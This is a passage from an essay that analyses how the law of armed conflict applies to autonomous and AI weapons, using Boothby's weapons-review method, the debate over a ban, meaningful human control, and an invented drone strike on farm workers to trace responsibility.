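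The British campaign group Article 36 (2015), which shares its name with the provision, took a different view in Geneva, telling states that the law is "a human framework, addressed to humans" and that a machine's calculations are not legal judgements. Boothby partly agrees. He warned his Brussels audience against anthropomorphic words such as "determine", and people using the vehicle as a tool can satisfy his acceptability criterion. The group's argument is harder to answer for weapons that would do the evaluating themselves. In his latest book, Boothby considers what such weapons would have to be able to do.

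### From legal rules to capabilities

Engineers cannot test compliance with the rule of distinction as a whole, so in *AI Warfare and the Law* Boothby breaks each rule into the separate things that an AI system would have to do. His Brussels slides give some of the resulting questions for attacks on people: whether the system will distinguish combatants, civilians and people who are out of the fight through wounds or surrender, whether it recognises doubt, and whether it will apply the rule about doubt.

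That rule, in Article 50 of the Protocol, requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat them as one. Suppose the vehicle's camera picks up a figure at the edge of a field carrying what could be a rifle or a spade. Recognition software typically produces a score, such as 95 percent "soldier". Boothby's question about recognising doubt is whether such a score is reliable. If, to use invented figures, the software gives that score to 1,000 people in a trial, about 950 of them should be soldiers. If only 700 are, the score is far too high, and the software will report near-certainty in many cases where there is real doubt.

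Applying the rule is a separate capability. Software with well-calibrated confidence scores would still break the law if its makers had set it to fire at 60 percent. But the Protocol gives no percentage, so somebody has to choose one. Even at a well-calibrated 95 percent, one in twenty of the people with that score would be a civilian. Nobody asks a rifleman for such a figure, and a ministry might find it uncomfortable to write one down. Boothby also rightly lists "confidence" among the words whose meaning needs care, because the software's score does not include a soldier's understanding of what a mistake would mean.

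For objects, the difficulty depends on why the object is a military target. Article 52 of the Protocol covers objects that contribute effectively to military action by their nature, location, purpose or use, if attacking them offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank is military by nature, so recognition and testing may be enough. A bridge may be military because of its location, but only while an armoured brigade is due to cross it. It looks the same after the brigade has gone, so a better camera would not help. Boothby asks whether the AI will assess the operational context, and suggests that a human briefing before the mission might help. An officer could tell an armed drone that a certain bridge is a target until noon. That would be far easier to approve, but mainly because the officer has made the legal judgement and left the drone to find the bridge.

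Purpose is harder still, because it means how the enemy intends to use an object. An empty school may become a target if the enemy plans to move a headquarters into it. The evidence would be an intercepted order or a prisoner's account, and the system would have to judge whether the plan was real. Under Article 52, a school is also presumed not to be in military use if there is doubt. Testers would need many past cases in which they knew the enemy's real intentions, and few armies will have them. A cautious reviewer would confine the drone to objects that are military by nature and to targets that a person has designated.

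Breaking rules down in this way makes vague assurances about compliance much easier to check, but some rules are hard to break down. The law forbids attacks whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians, and Boothby asks whether an AI can have a purpose. If it cannot, there is no capability to test, and the reviewer has to look at the intentions of the people who would deploy the weapon. He also asks how anyone could establish what a black-box system had made the object of its attack.

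### "It can" and "it will"

In his slides, Boothby distinguishes a test showing that a system can perform from one showing that it will, and he calls for realistic testing. For example, if a vehicle in a sales demonstration ignores a farmer and fires at a dummy in uniform, that shows it can tell them apart. The reviewer needs to know whether it will still do so with mud on the lens and smoke across the field.

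If the vehicle makes no mistakes in 100 independent trials, its true error rate could still be almost 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out an error rate above one in a thousand at that level would take about 3,000 faultless trials. Even then, the result holds only for conditions like those of the trials. If half the people on the test range are soldiers, a score that accurately reflects the probability that someone there is a soldier will overstate that probability in a village where one person in a hundred is.

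Good results may not satisfy a reviewer if nobody can explain them. Buchan notes that developers of neural networks cannot always say why a system acts as it does, so a good record may be "more luck than judgement". That is a little strong, since luck does not usually last for thousands of varied trials. But an explanation helps a reviewer judge how the system will behave in conditions that no one thought to test. A system that recognises soldiers by their equipment may work in a new country, while one that relies on the background of its training photographs will not. Buchan would require the technical experts to show that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they fail, he would allow the weapon only under restrictions, such as limiting it to defensive tasks or stable surroundings, or keeping it under constant human control. If those restrictions proved inadequate, the reviewer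 could reject the weapon.

### Systems that change after approval

A machine that learns in service may behave differently a month after testing, so the test results may no longer apply. Boothby says that properly constraining this learning is a significant problem, but he also notes how much human involvement there is in operations with learning systems.

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, and Buchan argues that an approved weapon becomes new again when it undergoes a material change. Altering software that defends a state's networks so that it pursues attackers into their own networks would count, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. He therefore rejects continuous review throughout a weapon's life, which Copeland and two co-authors have supported and which Australia foresees for autonomous weapons in its official guide. British policy, as Buchan quotes it, sounds stricter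 than his test, because Britain promises further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability.

His test works well if the ministry freezes the software before deployment and treats each update as a modification. The vehicle then runs the version that the reviewers examined, and they can consider whether each update is a material change. The test is harder to apply if the vehicle keeps learning in the field, because a series of small adjustments could gradually alter which people it fires at without any single modification to prompt a review. The ministry could discover this only by testing the vehicle regularly, which is close to the continuous review that Buchan thinks unnecessary. Freezing the software is simpler, but an army whose enemy often changes its camouflage will be reluctant to do so.

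Buchan requires a new review when a state's legal obligations change. If a government joined a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would have to review again the weapons it had already approved.

### Whether national reviews are enough

All of this assumes that states carry out reviews and take them seriously. More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than twenty known to conduct reviews. States that do usually keep the results secret. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy but denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, so it does not accept Boothby's view that every state has a customary duty to review.

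The campaign group Article 36 raised doubts about weapons reviews in a briefing paper for the Geneva talks of April 2016. It noted that no international body supervises the reviews and that states apply different legal standards. It also found a lack of evidence that reviews had ever stopped a problematic weapon. This is hard to interpret because a government would seldom announce that its lawyers had rejected a weapon, but the same secrecy gives outsiders little reason to be reassured.

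The group's main objection would remain even if every ministry followed Boothby's method carefully. Reviewers examine one weapon at a time, usually in small teams of mostly lawyers. The worry about autonomous weapons is a general loss of human control over force, which might result from many approvals that each looked reasonable. The states that want these weapons would be the only ones reviewing them, and each approval could become a precedent for the next. The group concluded that states should agree internationally on how much human control to require.

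Boothby's method does not adequately answer this objection, because a reviewer applies existing rules and has no authority to decide how far automation should go. But the method is no less useful for that. The group itself expected clear international rules to help national reviewers reach consistent decisions, and someone would still have to test whether a particular vehicle met those rules. The group also recommended borrowing from the regulation of medicines and pesticides, where regulators assess a product in several stages and reassess it when new evidence of harm appears. For a weapon whose software changes, that would be a clear improvement on a single approval before purchase.

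## The proposed ban, human control and responsibility for AI weapons

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch, a research and campaigning organisation, called on states to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. It argued mainly that these weapons could not comply with the law of armed conflict and that nobody would be held responsible for the unlawful deaths they caused.

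Human Rights Watch researcher Bonnie Docherty developed the legal argument at the first Geneva talks in May 2014, in the organisation's *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. She argued that where fighters mix with civilians, distinction depends on reading people's intentions from clues such as tone of voice and body language, which a robot could miss or misread. She also argued that proportionality needs human judgement, and that the relevant decision comes at the time of the attack, when no human would be involved, rather than when the commander deploys the robot.

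If Docherty is right about when proportionality must be judged, Boothby's desert mission is unlawful, because its planners judge it before take-off. But an officer who fires a cruise missile at a depot an hour's flight away also judges proportionality at launch, and few lawyers object. The officer knows which building the missile will hit and has good reason to think that little will change in an hour. Docherty's point is therefore strong when a lot can change between the decision and the explosion, which is close to the test Boothby applies.

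She also answered people who would allow autonomous weapons in narrow circumstances. She said they assume that armed forces will always obey the law, when some have little regard for it and others might be tempted in "dire circumstances" to use whatever is in their arsenals. Boothby's argument about deserts does not meet this objection, because he explains when a force may launch the aircraft, while she is worried that a force losing a war might use it over a city anyway.

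### Boothby's case against a ban

Boothby considers the proposed ban in *Autonomous Attack* (2015), an article for the 2013 volume of the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law*. After applying weapons law and targeting law, he asks whether a comprehensive ban is appropriate "at the present stage of technological development". The answer to that question depends partly on engineering and could change. Some of Human Rights Watch's claims are predictions about machines. Machines can now recognise uniforms, but reading the intentions of a person without one is still much harder.

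On 15 April 2015 Boothby gave evidence to the second CCW meeting of experts, on a panel with Jensen and Kathleen Lawand of the ICRC. Wareham (2015), in *Report on Activities*, records that Boothby and Jensen thought existing law was sufficient, opposed both a pre-emptive ban and a moratorium, and wanted states to concentrate on weapon reviews. Mary Wareham was an opponent who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, but her summary fits what Boothby wrote elsewhere.

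Seven months earlier, Boothby had told the San Remo round table that states should, for now, reject offensive autonomous weapons at the review stage. In his 2018 chapter on autonomy, as Opinio Juris quotes it, he still thought them "unlikely to be capable of applying" the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. He and Human Rights Watch would therefore have kept many of the same weapons out of service, but he wanted each state to refuse them for the time being, while Human Rights Watch wanted all states to renounce them together. The Opinio Juris reviewer, Markus Wagner, calls Boothby's position "centrist" and thinks it sensible because it takes the legal obstacles seriously without assuming that engineers can never overcome them.

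Several delegations doubted that national reviews could achieve what Boothby wanted. Lawand supported reviews but thought there were too many issues to leave to them alone, partly because states might apply the law inconsistently. India asked when a gradually changing weapon becomes new enough to need a review. China asked what the disadvantages of a ban would be, and why states had created the CCW and the Chemical Weapons Convention if Article 36 already existed. China's second question is a good one, because reviewers have no authority to make new rules. Boothby could reply that the general rules already prohibit any autonomous weapon that nobody can use lawfully, so a special ban would matter only for weapons that have a lawful use.

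Wareham reports that Human Rights Watch replied at the session that military lawyers had called the bans on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions unnecessary and unwise, and that these treaties had since saved hundreds of thousands of people. The laser ban is the closest precedent, because states agreed to it before armies had put such weapons into general use. But a ban on autonomy would be harder to draft and verify, because the laser ban is defined by a particular effect, permanent blindness, whereas autonomy is a way of choosing targets that a software update could add to an existing drone. Human Rights Watch hoped that a ban would also stigmatise the weapons and so influence states that did not join, an effect that does not depend on inspections.

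Another proposal at the session was a "legal pause", under which states would hold off on making new law and let development continue. The campaign group Article 36 asked in *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015) whether that would be a pause or "an active decision to pursue AWS" (autonomous weapon systems). In its experience, governments that already own a weapon argue that it must be legal because nobody has prohibited it.

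Britain's record partly supports this worry. The British delegation said in 2015 that the government had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons. Sari and Evans (2026) report in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* that in June 2025 the government announced more than £4 billion for autonomous systems. The two statements are compatible, since an autonomous system may carry no weapon or may leave firing to a person. Still, once the government has spent the money, it has more reason to resist a broad ban.

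The main weakness of Boothby's alternative is that most states do not carry out the reviews. He acknowledged this in a 2016 talk printed in the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *Weapons and international rule of law*, where he said that "too few" states comply with the duty and saw "evident dangers" in that while weapons technology was developing so fast. A ban would not necessarily work better, because a government that neglects its reviews might also stay out of a new treaty or ignore it. But outsiders would find it easier to object to a prohibited weapon than to a secret review that may never have taken place.

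### Meaningful human control

In the same 2018 chapter, Boothby applies existing law in one section and considers new law for autonomous "and certain highly automated" weapons in another. He discusses meaningful human control in the section on new law, so he appears to treat it as a proposal rather than a rule that already binds states. A loosely worded rule that included highly automated weapons could cover defences that navies and armies already rely on, such as the Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles approaching a ship.

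Even so, his reading of existing law requires a good deal of human control, since somebody must be able to take each precaution. In the chapter's summary, Boothby writes of "meaningful human intervention when needed". He includes "when needed" because he derives human control from existing duties, so how much the law requires depends on what the planners and the machine can do without that control. A state may demand more as a matter of policy. The United States, for example, told the 2015 meeting that its policy aims at "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

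Article 36 wanted an explicit legal requirement of control over every individual attack. The group argued that a user has less control over a weapon's effects when the weapon:

- operates for longer
- covers a wider area
- identifies targets by broader indicators
- works among more people and objects that match those indicators

An attack therefore has to be limited enough in time and space for a commander to make an informed judgement about it.

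A four-hour search for tanks over a small, empty stretch of desert does quite well on all four counts, and a search over a city does badly. Boothby and the campaign group Article 36 therefore have similar views on what makes a mission dangerous. But Article 36 wanted to prohibit systems that fire without a person "pulling the trigger or pressing the button", so it would reject the desert mission too. Boothby thinks the planners' judgement about all the tanks in the area can be enough, while the group wants a person to decide on each particular attack.

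The phrase attracted wide support in 2015, perhaps because it left this open. By Wareham's count, 18 of the 32 states that spoke in the opening debate expressed interest in it. France found it too vague, Switzerland called it "an ethical not legal issue", and India said its doubts had deepened. The campaign said that for its purposes the term "simply mirrors our call for a comprehensive ban". Boothby opposed the ban, so he could not consistently accept the term in that sense.

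Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) argues that human control guarantees that human perception and judgement inform each decision to use lethal force, as the existing legal rules of distinction and proportionality require. It also invokes the Martens clause, because existing law does not specifically address weapons without such control.

Greece asked in Boothby's session what legal basis a prohibition would have if the weapons could fully comply with the law. The Greek delegation could think only of the Martens clause and doubted that it was enough. But states do not need an existing legal rule to justify a new treaty, because they can prohibit something they find morally unacceptable. Boothby's legal analysis cannot show that they would be wrong to do so.

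Boothby comes closest to the moral question at the end of the chapter, where he favours California's approach to driverless cars, which is to find out what the technology can do and then decide whether it is acceptable. He admits that this is a "somewhat cold application of rather legalistic logic". Wagner, in the Opinio Juris review, wanted a closer look at the implications, since decisions about attacks routinely involve killing people and autonomous weapons may make it politically easier to start or continue a war. California can also take a bad car off the road, but once a state has shown that an autonomous weapon is useful, its rivals may not give theirs up.

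### Who answers for a wrongful strike

Human Rights Watch's other objection is that nobody would be accountable for a machine's errors. Military lawyers often reply that the commander would be. James Kraska of the US Naval War College makes this argument in *Command Accountability for AI Weapon Systems in the Law of Armed Conflict*. According to the abstract on the blog International Law Reporter (2021), there is no accountability gap because the commander is "always directly and individually accountable" for the weapons and methods used.

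Boothby thinks this is too simple, because legal responsibility requires rules that place specific obligations on identifiable people. Commanders have such obligations, and so do some of the people who handled the weapon before them. In *AI Warfare and the Law* he therefore works out the legal duties of each group in the supply chain.

An invented case shows why this matters. An army sends a drone to find and destroy towed artillery in a farming valley at harvest time. The drone attacks two tractors pulling trailers loaded with irrigation pipes, which it has classified as guns, and kills nine farm workers. An inquiry looks at everyone involved:

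- **The software designers** trained the recognition system on thousands of pictures of guns and very few of farm machinery.
- **The manufacturer** noticed in its own trials that the drone sometimes mistook pipes for gun barrels, and mentioned this only in a technical annex.
- **The procurement officers** specified how many guns the drone had to find, but set no limit on false alarms.
- **The testers** used a military range with no farm vehicles on it.
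- **The legal reviewer** read the annex and approved the drone only for areas without farm traffic.
- **The ministry official** who brought the drone into service left that condition out of the operating manual.
- **The commander** knew that the harvest had begun, but not that pipes confused the drone.
- **The operator** was supervising six drones and saw the tractors for four seconds before the missile left.

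For cases like this, Boothby asks whether an act was part of a person's duties, whether the person fell short of the required standard, whether a bad outcome resulted and whether the person should be blamed. He also asks what other factors were partly responsible and what the primary cause was.

The ministry official is the easiest case. The official's job included passing on the reviewer's conditions, but the official did not do so, and the commander would probably have obeyed the condition. Blame seems fair unless, for example, a superior had ordered a shorter manual. The operator had a duty to stop unlawful attacks, but nobody can reliably tell a pipe from a gun barrel in four seconds while watching five other screens. The operator probably met any reasonable standard, and the inquiry should examine whoever decided that one person could supervise six drones.

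The designers' responsibility is harder to judge. They owed their employer competent work, but whether that included photographing tractors depends on what the customer had asked for, and the procurement officers had not asked about false alarms. The testers could offer much the same defence. The commander did have a duty under the law of armed conflict to take feasible precautions, and knew that farm workers were in the valley. Whether the commander should have asked how the drone would respond to their vehicles depends on what the manual and training had led commanders to expect.

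The primary cause is the most debatable part. More pictures of tractors, a better test range or a complete manual might each have saved the workers, so asking what would have prevented the strike does not single out one party. An inquiry might choose the missing condition, because the army knew of the danger by then and one sentence would have dealt with it. That is a judgement about whose failure was worst, and another inquiry could reasonably choose the manufacturer's silence.

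Spreading responsibility so widely is risky because, in the valley, eight sets of people could each point to somebody else. Wagner complained in Opinio Juris that Boothby's 2018 chapter dealt too briefly with responsibility in complex systems, which can become "systems of organized irresponsibility". Boothby's later book covers the subject at greater length, and his questions make evasion harder by tying each person to a definite duty. Kraska's approach still has the advantage that somebody is always accountable, which gives commanders a strong reason to ask awkward questions before a launch. The two approaches can be combined if people can be held accountable without being found guilty. For example, a navy may remove a captain whose ship runs aground during another officer's watch, and still investigate the officer and the chart.

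### Intent and knowledge

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty governing the International Criminal Court, a crime normally requires intent and knowledge, not just carelessness. The obvious war crime here would be intentionally directing an attack against civilians, but everyone in the example expected the drone to attack guns. As Boothby points out, a machine has no criminal responsibility, and a commander who is unaware of a crime lacks the necessary intent and knowledge. He raises the possibility that the software designer is the perpetrator, but using too few pictures of tractors is at most negligence.

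Command responsibility seems more promising, because it can apply to a military commander who should have known what subordinates were doing. Boothby asks whether the commander should have known. But the doctrine applies only if the subordinates committed a crime. The drone cannot commit one and the operator did not intend to harm civilians, so there was no crime for the commander to prevent.

If the commander had instead been told of the condition and sent the drone anyway, that would look like recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) includes recklessness, along with intent and knowledge, among the mental states that could connect a person to an unlawful attack. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, but most lawyers think the Rome Statute's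 general rule excludes it. Unpredictable software also makes recklessness harder to prove, because the prosecutor has to show that the accused knew of the risk.

A human pilot who honestly mistook the tractors for guns would not be guilty of intentionally attacking civilians either, so this gap existed before autonomous weapons. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, disputes that mistakes in war must always leave such gaps, with or without AI. Because the gap also exists for human pilots, Human Rights Watch's objection is a weaker reason to treat machines differently in cases of honest error, but it is stronger for more capable systems. Boothby asks who "directs" an attack when a general AI selects the target and arranges the strike itself. The commander in the valley at least chose the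 area and the type of target. If an officer told a system only to slow the enemy's advance, it would be hard to say that any person had directed the resulting attack.

People and institutions can be held responsible even when nobody has committed a crime. Boothby also lists negligence, product liability, contract, employment law, service discipline and official inquiries. The army could discipline the official and the ministry could sue the manufacturer. Under Additional Protocol I, the state is responsible for what its forces do and may owe compensation if they broke the law. Good records would help establish responsibility. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that AI systems can make commanders more accountable by recording what information was considered and which options were rejected. In the valley case, a log could prove that the operator had only four seconds, but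 it could not prove criminal intent, because nobody had any.

Similar problems arise when a person formally approves each strike. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, imagine a missile attack on a supposed weapons cache that turns out to be a shelter for displaced families. They ask whether the programmers, procurement officers, operators, commanders or their superiors are criminally responsible, a list close to Boothby's. They also complain that UN experts have concentrated on outlawing fully autonomous weapons, although nominal human involvement is dangerous too. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover a system in which a person formally approves each strike, but Boothby's questions would still apply, because they concern anyone with a duty, whether a person or a machine chose the target.

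### What industry owes

The manufacturer in the example may have broken a contract, but Sari and Evans point out that industry is not obliged to ensure that its products comply with the law of armed conflict. They write about Britain, where companies now drive much of the development of military AI. A firm could spend years on a system and learn only afterwards that the armed forces cannot lawfully use it. The Ministry of Defence would then have to pay for an expensive redesign or risk breaking the law.

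They blame the ministry more than the companies. The section on legal and ethical questions in the ministry's main guidance on military AI has almost fifty paragraphs on ethics and three on law. They want the ministry to work out what its legal obligations require, set detailed expectations for industry and talk to businesses early in development.

This fills a gap in Boothby's chain of questions, which begins with a person's duties, because the law of armed conflict may provide none for a software designer. If the ministry's contract had set a maximum rate of false alarms and required the drone to ignore farm vehicles, the designers and the manufacturer would have had a definite standard to meet. Boothby's method of breaking legal rules down into capabilities could supply such terms. The armed forces would keep their own obligations because, as Sari and Evans put it, people who delegate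 tasks to machines "do not delegate their duty" to respect the law.

### New rules in Geneva

Few governments now dispute Boothby's starting point. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed, by 159 votes to two with five abstentions, that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. Sari and Evans add that it is still very uncertain how particular rules apply, which leaves states plenty of room to argue about new rules.

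Van Coller reports that in *AI Warfare and the Law*, published in January 2025, Boothby thought it probably unrealistic to expect new law soon. In slides from later that year, he noted that delegations at the CCW were discussing options for a text. He thought the result might be "a 2-tier approach", with prohibitions on some autonomous weapons and restrictions on others, but called the outcome uncertain.

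The delegations had been working since November 2023 under a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The Science Diplomat reported in "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty" (November 2026) that governments in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft the text, and states left open whether it will be legally binding. The Science Diplomat also reported that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement and that Russia has resisted binding rules.

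That agreement does not refute Boothby's forecast, because there is still no new treaty nearly two years after his book appeared, and the experts' text may never become binding. But governments that were discussing options for a text in 2025 have now agreed to develop rules, so new law is somewhat more likely than when he wrote. Failure in Geneva would not show that he was right to think existing law sufficient, since talks can fail because powerful states do not want to be constrained.

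If the proposed ban covers only weapons that nobody can legally use today, a reviewer who follows Boothby's criteria would already have rejected them. The ICRC has recommended also banning autonomous weapons that target people, however accurate they are. A binding rule of that kind would forbid some weapons that could meet Boothby's criteria.
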